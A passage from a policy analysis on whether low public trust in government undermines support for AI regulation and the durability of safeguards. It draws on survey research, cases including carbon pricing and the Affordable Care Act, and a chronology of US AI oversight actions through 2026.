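The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different attitudes. Bullock and colleagues mostly asked whether governments could regulate AI, which is close to asking whether people trust the government's competence on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about general trust. People who think AI regulation would work have a reason to want it, whatever they otherwise think of the government.

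A check by Bullock and colleagues helps to test this explanation. They repeated the analysis with only the question that asked directly about trust, without the two about the government's power to regulate. The coefficient for slowing AI fell by half, from 0.16 to 0.08, and the one for bans fell from 0.12 to 0.08. The people and the policies were the same, so the difference must come from the two questions about power. The researchers warned that their three-question measure might reflect regulatory competence and apply less well to trust in government more broadly.

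To estimate roughly how much of the disagreement this removes, suppose that people with low trust averaged 2 on the seven-point scale and people with high trust averaged 6. That 4-point gap is about 2.3 standard deviations on the single question, so the coefficient of 0.08 implies a difference in support of about 0.18 standard deviations. On the three-question measure, the same gap implies a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations.

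In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, the estimated difference between people with high and low trust was 0.08 standard deviations, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.17. The single-question result is just outside this range and is itself quite uncertain. The three-question result is far outside it. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the questions about government power.

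The policies also differed. Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" commits a person to very little, while slowing down or banning AI could mean giving something up. If trust matters more when a policy requires sacrifice, it should have been more strongly related to support for bans than to support for slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues found that the coefficient for bans was no larger than the one for slowing AI on either measure. This isn't a strong test, because the bans concerned sentient or smarter-than-human AI, which most people in 2023 could not imagine missing.

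The timing of the surveys could also matter. Democrats were the more trusting party in 2023, under Biden, and Republicans were in December 2025, under Trump. Democrats tend to want more AI regulation under either president. More trusting Americans could therefore have been more supportive of regulation in the first survey and less supportive in the second, even if trust had no effect on anyone's support.

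Neither team controlled directly for party. However, political orientation had almost no relationship with support for slowing AI in the 2023 survey, so party probably explains little of that result. Party may explain more of the American answers in 2025, but Lundgren and Tallberg estimated the relationship for all seven countries together, so a negative relationship in one country could have cancelled out a positive one in another.

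Careless answers may also have hidden a weak relationship. Lundgren and Tallberg told survey respondents to ignore a question about news sources and select only radio and TikTok. About 39% of all respondents, and 43.5% of Americans, didn't. People who answer without reading add random variation, which tends to make real relationships look weaker.

### What people choose when policies compete

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Its rules came from either government authorities or technology companies and applied either nationally or internationally. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Before each set of three, they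 read a short description of the benefits and risks.

The researchers combined the proposals' features at random, so they could measure how much each one changed people's choices. A safety aim raised the probability that people would choose a proposal by about 12 percentage points overall and by 17 points in the United States. Giving authority to government rather than companies raised it by only about 3 points, both overall and in the United States. Making the rules international rather than national also raised it by about 3 points overall, but Americans had no clear preference.

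These figures understate people's preferences somewhat, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, and Americans chose it about 65% of the time. When only one proposal gave authority to the government, people chose that one about 52% or 53% of the time.

Both majorities are much smaller than those in polls where people judge one issue at a time. In the Fox News poll in May, 80% put protecting the public ahead of innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 62% preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. People in the experiment weighed several features at once, so someone who preferred government authority might still have chosen a company-led proposal because its aim was safety. Careless answers would also have pulled the results toward 50%.

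The weak preference for government varied by subject and country. People had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI in the workplace, but they preferred governments by about 5 points for AI in policing and 3 for AI in war. Chinese respondents preferred governments by about 10 points overall, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies.

Trust in government seems to matter more for the choice between government and company authority than it did for the general question about regulation. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government authority. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits the polls about who should regulate AI. Low trust may lead people to look for a different regulator without making them want fewer rules. In Navigator's October survey, for instance, independent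 experts were more popular than a new federal agency.

On average, people rated even the less popular features slightly above the midpoint of the scale, including proposals in which companies would write the rules. So support for "regulation" in a poll doesn't always mean support for government control.

### Whether trust causes support

The experiment randomly assigned features to proposals, but researchers cannot randomly assign people a level of trust. The findings about trust are therefore correlations, and several things could produce them even if trust had no effect on support.

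Support for AI rules could also affect trust in the government. Someone who badly wants AI slowed down may come to believe that the government can do it, because doubting it would make them feel helpless. Policy can also change trust. Aghion and colleagues found that after communist governments gave up control of their economies, distrust of civil servants grew by about 13 percentage points more in those countries than in established market economies. Corruption also increased in many of them, so people may have been reacting to officials' conduct.

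In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed in an experiment that a government's use of AI can change trust in it. They gave people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run by humans or with the help of AI. Descriptions that emphasized efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. When the descriptions emphasized that officials could not understand, reverse or challenge the AI's decisions, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A government that uses AI badly could therefore lose the trust it needs to regulate AI and also give people a reason to want stricter rules.

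Another possible cause is that some respondents tend to agree with a pollster's statements. In the 2023 survey, agreeing with any of the three statements about bans counted as support, and agreeing that governments could enforce regulations counted as trust, so a habit of agreeing would make the two rise together. Bullock and colleagues reduced this problem in their measure of support for slowing AI by including a statement against regulation, and they acknowledged that measuring everything in one survey can create false relationships.

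Statistical controls can't fully solve these problems. Researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and some adjustments hide part of the effect they want to measure. If trust in the government makes people less afraid of AI, and less fear makes them less supportive of rules, then controlling for perceived risk removes that part of trust's effect.

A direct test would need to change trust among randomly chosen people and then measure their support for AI rules, but trust is hard to change. Hetherington and Rudolph told Sides that telling people about things the government had done well raised trust slightly among Democrats and not at all among Republicans. They also found that people trusted individual departments and agencies much more than "the government in Washington", and they advised anyone proposing a government program to talk about the specific part of government that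 would run it.

Researchers can randomly vary how a rule is described more easily than they can vary trust. If distrust of the president lowers support for a safety test, Democrats should support the test less when they read that the Trump administration would run it than when they read that government experts would. Researchers could also vary which party endorses the test.

An experiment should also test the effect of costs. One random group could read that a testing requirement would add several dollars a month to the price of an AI service, and another could read nothing about price. If Hetherington is right, the price would reduce support more among people with low trust than among people with high trust. Reasons for regulation can also change support. According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that telling people AI could replace jobs increased support for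 regulation among those who knew more about technology.

Even if the whole relationship in the 2023 survey were causal, low trust would not turn most people against slowing AI. Support would fall by about 0.16 points for each point of trust lost. Average trust on the three-question measure was 4.2, so if everyone's trust fell to the minimum of 1, average support would fall from 4.8 to about 4.3, still slightly on the supportive side of neutral. A one-point fall in perceived risk would lower support by about as much, nearly half a point.

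People's stated support for AI rules therefore seems to depend more on their fear of AI than on their trust in the government. This may not hold for rules that raise prices or take away a product, because neither study included questions about a rule with a downside that respondents would notice.

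## What other policies show about trust and durability

In surveys, few people oppose AI rules because they distrust the government. Low trust could still cause problems once a rule exists and people have to administer, obey and defend it. Political scientists have studied this stage for taxes, health care, spending programs and presidential orders.

### What keeps a policy in force

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines why some major American reforms lasted after Congress passed them and others did not. It focuses on reforms meant to benefit the general public, which often have powerful interest groups opposing them and none supporting them. According to Steven Kelman's column *How to sustain reforms* (2008), the book uses six case studies and concludes that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy.

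Airline deregulation fits this conclusion. In 1978 Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes, and it later closed the agency that had controlled both. By then the airlines had rebuilt their networks around competition, so bringing back controlled fares would have meant creating a new regulator and fighting most of the industry. The 1986 tax reform closed many tax breaks, but the same congressional committees could still write new ones, and they soon did.

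General trust in government doesn't explain why airline deregulation lasted and the 1986 tax reform didn't. Trust was near a low point when Congress deregulated the airlines and had partly recovered by the time it passed the tax reform. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and a distrustful public may have liked deregulation because it reduced the government's role.

Ordinary federal programs are also less secure than people tend to assume. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the survival of all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, which rose when control of Congress changed parties. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a program has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending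 in each of its first ten years. If the annual chance is constant, the chance over the decade is about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰) to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature, which might make such orders seem far more fragile. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president ends it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of revocation changes over an order's life, and found that an order's lifespan depended on both its own features and the later political climate.

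*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on this work, summarizes her finding that presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors whose ideology was far from their own. She also found that they were less likely to revoke an order that rested on a statute, concerned foreign policy or was issued when the president and Congress belonged to different parties. Such orders tend to be less controversial.

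The manuscript's own data cover 2,951 orders between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 33% of them and substantively amended 11%. In an average year, an order had a 1.1% chance of being revoked. But many orders deal with routine administration, so this average is a poor guide to the chance that a prominent order on a disputed subject will be revoked.

Some policies become harder to remove as they age because people come to depend on them. Social Security is the standard example. But Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that policies don't automatically create the supporters who would protect them, and that some undermine themselves. A policy can impose unexpected losses on an organized group. Politicians can draw voters' attention to what they lose under the policy, which works well because people usually mind a loss more than they welcome an equal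 gain. New alternatives can also make the existing policy look clumsy.

### Four ways low trust could weaken a safeguard

Low trust could weaken regulation before a law passes. Legislators who expect voters to be suspicious of a new regulator may give it narrow powers, a small budget or an expiry date, or may rely on voluntary commitments instead. A weak regulator then achieves little, and few people defend it. This explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete, because Congress has created a strong regulator while trust was low. In 2010, when general trust was 22% in Bell's series, it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual budget. That arrangement did not guarantee the bureau's funding, because Congress cut the limit on that money by almost half in 2025.

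Distrust could also reduce compliance. People who think a regulator is incompetent or biased may ignore it. Companies that expect the next president to cancel a rule have little reason to spend money on meeting it, and may prefer to delay it in court. If few companies comply, the rule's supporters have no results to cite. Evidence that people and companies with low trust comply as often as others would weaken this argument, especially if inspections and penalties predicted compliance better than trust did. For companies, beliefs about the next election may matter more than the public's opinion of the government.

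Distrust might make repeal less politically risky, because voters who never believed a rule worked are unlikely to punish a new government for ending it. If this is right, we would expect politicians to repeal more rules when the public is distrustful, and to lose few votes by doing so.

*Between Two Fires* offers some evidence against this, although it measures disapproval of the sitting president rather than trust in government. When disapproval rose from 28% to 46%, the odds that the president would revoke a given order fell by 83%, which would reduce the average chance of 1.1% a year to about 0.2%. Presidents also revoked fewer orders in election years and when the opposing party controlled Congress. Unpopular presidents apparently have to worry about the reaction to a visible reversal, so public distrust of the president who would repeal a rule may protect it.

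Timing is another possible explanation for the result. New presidents often cancel a batch of their predecessor's orders in their first year, when their own disapproval ratings are usually low. The analysis adjusts for the year of a president's term, but only with a straight-line trend, which would fit a first-year burst of cancellations poorly. The data also end in 2013, so they don't include Trump's first day back in office in 2025, when he canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the main one on AI.

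Disapproval had no clear effect on amendments, which attract less attention than revocations. Public opinion may therefore do little to stop a president from quietly weakening a safeguard. The data on orders also can't show when an agency stops enforcing an order that hasn't been revoked.

Opponents can also use low trust to make the debate about the government instead of the danger a rule is meant to address. They can describe a safety test as censorship or a power grab by Washington, which people who already distrust Washington will find easy to believe. Politicians who backed the rule then begin to see it as a liability. If this works because of low trust, hostile descriptions should reduce support more among distrustful people than among trusting ones.

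### What happened to carbon prices

A carbon price charges polluters for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit. Many economists consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it is unpopular. Researchers have studied the role of trust in that unpopularity more closely than they have for most policies. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes a study of 23 European countries in which three quarters of people believed that climate change was real and dangerous, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Malcolm Fairbrother, one of the researchers, concluded that political distrust was a more serious barrier to climate action than denial of the problem.

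A later experiment comes close to testing whether distrust makes a policy's costs more damaging to public support. *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?* (Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin, 2025) reports a 2021 survey that asked 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland about 16 climate policies. The survey measured trust with nine questions about politicians, such as whether they tell the truth, are corrupt or do their jobs well. For most of the policies, it randomly varied the wording of the question, and some versions mentioned or implied higher costs. For instance, one group might read only that the government would require more efficient products, while another read that this would make the products more expensive.

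Support for costly versions was about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale. It dropped much more among people with low trust, while people with high trust supported costly policies almost as much as those with no stated cost. When no cost was stated, trust made little difference. This pattern held in all four countries and matches Hetherington's argument that trust matters most when a policy requires sacrifice.

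Regulations were generally the most popular policies and taxes the least. Three of the four most popular policies were rules on vehicle efficiency, building efficiency and clean electricity use. When respondents were told that a fuel tax would be offset elsewhere, support for it rose and the gap between trusting and distrustful people narrowed.

Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) explains the result by people with low trust being more likely to overestimate what climate policies cost. This is plausible, but Fairbrother and colleagues inferred it from how support changed between versions, without asking anyone to estimate a cost. People with low trust might instead judge the cost accurately but doubt they will get anything for it. The respondents came from opt-in panels, and the experiment measured support for policies on paper, which may be a poor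 guide to whether a government can keep a policy in force.

Australia repealed a national carbon price after two years. Before the 2010 election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard promised that there would be no carbon tax under her government. She then introduced a price of 23 Australian dollars a ton, which began in July 2012. The law required a few hundred of the largest emitters to pay it. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, called it a tax on everyone and blamed it for higher electricity bills, although households received tax cuts and higher benefits to compensate them. Fairbrother and colleagues cite the election of his government, which campaigned on repeal, as an example of public hostility to such taxes. Parliament ended the price in July 2014.

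Gillard's broken promise gave voters a specific reason to doubt her integrity, which fits the idea that opponents can exploit distrust. Party control is a strong rival explanation for the repeal, because Abbott had promised it and won the election. His government also tried to abolish a public bank that lent money for clean energy, but the Senate refused. The bank had its own money and a growing list of borrowers, and it charged households nothing at the gas station or on their electricity bills.

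Canada makes a better test because the party that created its consumer carbon price also ended it. The Liberal government began charging consumers for the carbon in fuel in 2019 and returned most of the money to households. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a Liberal, became prime minister in March 2025, and the charge ended on April 1, shortly before an election that his party won. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) emphasizes that large industrial emitters would still pay a carbon price. A government briefing that October, *Appearance before the Standing Committee of Finance (FINA)* (2025), confirmed that a bill to amend the carbon pricing law would remove only the consumer part.

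Visibility explains better than distrust of the government why one price ended and the other survived, because drivers could see what they paid for fuel, while the industrial price reached them only indirectly. Distrust can't by itself explain the difference, since the same government ran both prices at the same time, but it may have made the visible charge more damaging. Fairbrother and colleagues cite research finding that returning the revenue did little, if anything, to make carbon pricing more acceptable in Canada or Switzerland. Promises of compensation worked better in their experiment, perhaps because respondents had no reason to question a hypothetical offset, while real taxpayers have to believe they will get the money.

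British Columbia had charged its own carbon tax since 2008. During the October 2024 election campaign, as the province's Conservatives rose in the polls, Premier David Eby promised to end it. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A eulogy for carbon pricing and what comes next* notes that federal rules prevented him from doing so at the time. When Ottawa removed its requirement, the province dropped the tax too, even though it had been in force for more than 16 years.

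Canada's federal Conservatives have also attacked the industrial carbon price, according to the center, so it may not last either. Greenpeace Canada criticized a deal in which the federal government agreed to support a new pipeline if Alberta raised its carbon price. The deal suggests that the price has survived partly because governments can bargain with it, whatever the public thinks of it.

### Why the health law survived

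Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in 2010. In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress and had promised for seven years to repeal it. General trust in government was low throughout. The House voted for repeal by 217 to 213, but the Senate rejected a narrower bill by 51 to 49, and three Republicans voted against it.

By 2017, when Republicans in Congress tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act, about 20 million people had gained insurance under it. Hospitals depended on the payments for their care, and several Republican governors wanted to keep the federal money. A trusted government might have found the law easier to defend, but even people who distrusted the government could see what they would lose. The repeal failed narrowly, and one more Republican vote might have changed the result. Republicans' failure to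 agree on a replacement may have mattered as much as the law's beneficiaries.

In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler argue from their research on the Affordable Care Act that delivering benefits doesn't always win support for a policy. Someone might get cheaper insurance and still oppose the law out of party loyalty, or not realize where the help came from.

Although the main law survived, Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress and the courts later removed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some of which had never taken effect. He traces this partly to trade-offs between getting the law enacted and making it last. One such trade-off involved a planned tax on expensive employer insurance. Its distant start date made it easier to accept in 2010 but gave unions and employers years to fight it. Congress delayed the tax twice and repealed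 it in 2019, before anyone had paid it.

The law also created an independent board of experts to limit spending by Medicare, the federal health program for older people. Its proposals were to take effect automatically unless Congress replaced them. Opponents called it a panel of unelected officials who would ration care. No president ever appointed a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. This suggests that independent experts may not escape the public's distrust of politicians, though distrust was at most part of the cause. Doctors' groups and drug companies opposed the board for their own reasons, and Medicare's costs grew too slowly to require its proposals.

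The table compares parts of the health law with the carbon prices.

| Policy | Cost that households could see | Who stood to lose from repeal | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider health coverage | Small for most people | Patients, hospitals and states | Survived the repeal votes of 2017 |
| Penalty for having no insurance | A charge on the tax return | Mainly insurers | Congress cut it to zero in December 2017 |
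| Australia's carbon price | Higher electricity bills | Few organized groups | Repealed in 2014 |
| Canada's consumer carbon price | Higher fuel prices | Households that received rebates | Ended in 2025 |
| Canada's industrial carbon price | Little | Companies that had invested in cutting emissions | Still in force |

In both Canada and the United States, politicians removed a charge that people could see and kept another part of the same law. The level of trust was the same for both parts, so it can't explain why only one was removed. Low trust could still have magnified the effect of visible costs, as in the European experiment. A public with high trust might have accepted the charges, as Sweden has accepted a carbon tax since 1991, but Sweden cut other taxes when it introduced the carbon tax and for a long time gave industry lower rates.

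Canada's rebates also show that having many beneficiaries isn't enough. Millions of households received the money, but no organization represented them, and many focused more on fuel prices than on the rebates.

### What pandemic rules add

The COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious case for studying how trust affects compliance, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Governments asked hundreds of millions of people to wear masks, stay at home and accept vaccines, often where no official could check. A rule for the most advanced AI models would apply to a few companies, and inspectors could examine their records and computers.

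A closer parallel is the November 2021 federal rule that told companies with at least 100 employees to require vaccination or weekly testing. It covered about 84 million workers. Business groups and Republican-led states sued, arguing that the workplace safety agency had exceeded its powers, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. The same day, the court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that took federal money, because it found that Congress had given the health department enough authority.

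Public trust in the government was the same for both rules, and the court distinguished them by the powers Congress had granted. Distrust could still matter if it leads legislators to grant narrow or vague powers. But the workplace safety law dates from 1970, when trust was much higher, so low trust can't explain its limits.

### Low trust and trust that changes sides

Constant public distrust of the government is a different problem from trust that shifts between the parties' supporters. When trust is low but steady, every administration's safeguards face about the same suspicion, and an election doesn't weaken them much. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act under those conditions, and most of it survived.

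People's tendency to trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency could do more harm. When a Republican succeeds a Democrat as president, Republican voters' trust in the government rises, so if the new president proposes to close a testing agency the Democrat created, they are ready to believe the government's reasons. Democrats who liked the agency now distrust the officials running it and may defend it less firmly. The same could happen to a Republican safeguard after a Democratic victory.

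Poland offers some evidence that trust can work against a safeguard that the people in power don't want. At the time of the European survey, its nationalist government was under pressure from the European Union to adopt climate policies and often criticized them. Fairbrother and colleagues found that Poles who trusted politicians supported some of these policies less, and suggested that these Poles were following the government's lead.

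The studies of programs and executive orders show that both are more likely to end when party control changes, but not that trust is the reason. A new president has different aims and would cancel some orders even if nobody's trust had changed. The University of Chicago notes a spike in the number of programs ended in 1981, the first year of the Reagan administration. Judging by Gallup's figures, the president's-party effect was probably much smaller then, so a change of control can apparently end programs without large swings in trust.

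Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing similar changes of president in different periods. If swings in trust make repeal easier, a new president should cancel more of the other party's executive orders now than in the 1970s, after accounting for how far apart the two presidents' policies are. Trump's first day in 2025 would fit this prediction, but he favors executive orders more than most presidents do, and one president isn't enough to establish a trend.

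### Where AI rules resemble these policies

Many proposed AI rules put their direct costs on a few large companies, as Canada's industrial carbon price does. The European experiment suggests that low trust does little harm to such rules as long as people see no cost to themselves. Widespread distrust of AI companies may also give AI safeguards some protection that a tax on drivers lacks.

That advantage can disappear, as it did in Australia. The country's carbon price also fell on large companies, but opponents persuaded voters to think about their own bills. AI companies could blame a testing rule for higher subscription prices, delayed products or lost jobs. More than a billion people use AI, so these warnings would concern products that many voters use. Opponents could also say that the rule lets officials decide what people may ask a chatbot, which could persuade voters even if they saw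 no price increases, delays or job losses.

The weakest point of an AI safeguard is probably that its benefit is hard to see. The health law gave people insurance cards and paid hospitals, but if a safety test prevents a cyberattack, nobody knows who the victim would have been, and the test may seem unnecessary because nothing happened. In *Reinventing Reform*, Elaine Kamarck, who ran a government reform program under President Clinton, observes that reform is almost always unpopular in the short term and that leaders have often left office by the time it produces results. Voters may never see the benefit of a rule that prevents a disaster.

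In that respect AI rules are close to the public-interest reforms that Patashnik studied, and they may need defenders other than the people they protect. Independent auditors would lose business if a testing requirement ended. Companies that had paid for safety teams might want their rivals to bear the same expense. Insurers could come to rely on test results to set prices. These groups may not appear, though, and auditors who depend on AI companies for work might prefer weak rules to strict ones.

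AI also changes much faster than most regulated industries. Federal programs are most vulnerable in their first ten years, and a rule written for today's models may look outdated within two. Congress would have to revise it often or let an agency do so. Frequent votes would give opponents repeated chances to weaken the rule. Giving an agency broad powers would require more trust in its officials and could lead to a court challenge.

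Repeal can also have effects that a later government can't undo, even by restoring the policy. Australia could bring back a carbon price, and Congress could restore an insurance penalty. But if a company publishes a dangerous AI model for anyone to download while no testing rule is in force, a new rule won't remove the copies.

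## What has happened to AI safeguards so far

The broadest federal rules on AI lasted less than 15 months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. No known model had needed that much computing at the time. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule for these reports but never finished it.

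The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Most Republicans had little confidence in the government to regulate AI at the time, so the repeal carried little risk for Trump with his own voters. But he would almost certainly have revoked the order even if the public had trusted the government more, because he had promised to and wanted a different policy. Three days after revoking it, he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. New Space Economy's *Trump signs executive order to promote advanced AI innovation and cybersecurity* (2026) lists that order with his later 2025 orders promoting AI exports, faster permits for data centers and "unbiased" AI in government purchases.

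### The federal testing institute

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before release. No statute protected the institute, so the new administration could have closed it after the change of president, but it stayed open.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It still tests models under voluntary agreements but focuses on national security risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

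When Lutnick announced the change, he said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. This is one of the few cases in which an official attacked an AI safeguard by appealing to distrust of government. But there is no sign that he was responding to public pressure, since most voters had probably never heard of the institute. The institute's survival suggests that a new president may keep an office that serves his purposes, even when he cancels the order that gave it much of its work.

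### The orders of 2026

In the spring of 2026 the administration moved toward more oversight. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI attributes the change to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. (He is not the Bullock who led the 2023 survey on trust.) Some officials even discussed requiring companies to get a license before releasing their most advanced models, as drug makers must.

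Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. He called off the signing after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump said publicly that he didn't want to put a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) also quotes him as saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

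He signed a revised version on June 2. The May draft would have let developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The June order cut this to 30 days. Both versions made access voluntary.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models it covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. It says that nothing in its section on advanced models authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so citizens could not sue under the order if an agency neglected the program.

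Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that open-ended orders like this one could give officials more ways to control AI, including its content. Thierer's objection depends on distrust of officials, but technology executives and a former adviser reportedly persuaded Trump to postpone the May draft. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes another stalled draft order, which would have created a self-regulatory organization for companies that build the most advanced models.

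On June 12, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Charlie Bullock explains that in practice Anthropic had to end public access altogether. The department cited a security vulnerability, and commentators disagreed about how serious it was.

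The department could lift such a restriction as quickly as it had imposed it. By December the public could use a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, so either the restriction had ended or it did not apply to that version.

This was the strictest known federal action against a released American AI model, and it came from an administration that opposed strict rules in principle. The government could act without public trust or even public attention. Charlie Bullock objects that officials improvised with powers Congress had designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. People who distrust the administration would have had little assurance that it was acting on the danger rather than on a grievance against Anthropic.

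### Promises by companies

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do. More companies joined later. Because the companies had made these promises themselves, no president could revoke them.

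The companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50% overall and 17% on protecting models from theft, although a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The commitments carried no penalty under either president, so the change of party can't explain these scores.

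Trump rejected new AI rules on September 14, 2026, as several AI executives called for slower development and more regulation. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

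This kind of safeguard depends entirely on people's trust in one politician, and most Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. It would also end with his term, because nothing would bind the next president to the same judgment.

The administration has a more developed case for light rules. The June order attributes America's lead in AI to its industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden companies with regulation. Trump also says that whoever wins in AI wins overall, so a rule that slows American companies could give China an advantage. The White House also wants one national standard. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* says the administration considers AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

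Parts of this case are reasonable. Companies release the same model in every state, and officials could easily write a rule that is out of date before it takes effect. But the argument about China is weaker against audits and incident reports, which don't have to delay a release by much. The Fable 5 episode also suggests that light rules can lead to heavy intervention when officials discover a danger and have no agreed way to handle it.

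Fifteen days after the post about a strong and smart president, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's company xAI. The agreement is officially called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 promises, were not among the six.

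*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, under the agreement, the companies would adopt strong internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review reports from internal and external auditors. According to the agreement, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

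Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes his prediction that the companies would be "policing each other". The agreement sets no consequences for a company that breaks it, as 商傳媒 reported in October. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but a board without legal powers could do little more than publicize a violation.

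*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the agreement more favorably, as a step toward an industry standard for governing advanced AI that still leaves questions unanswered. Voluntary standards can gain some force over time. Insurers or large customers might require companies to pass an audit, and the Federal Trade Commission could use consumer protection law to take action against a company that publicly claimed to have passed an audit it had failed.

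The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore too early to judge whether they will keep the agreement or how strict the auditors they choose will be.

Public opinion seems to have influenced the agreement. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. But those fears were about the technology. An agreement in which the companies check themselves would have been an odd way for Trump to address distrust of the government or the companies.

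### Attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she hadn't known it contained the ban and would have voted against it if she had.

Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to remove the ban. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect children and musicians. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

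The margin makes senators look more united than they were. Once the compromise had failed, the ban's supporters had little to gain from a losing vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. The dispute before the vote is better evidence of Senate opinion. Enough Republicans objected to make passage doubtful, even though budget bills need only a simple majority and the party held 53 of 100 seats.

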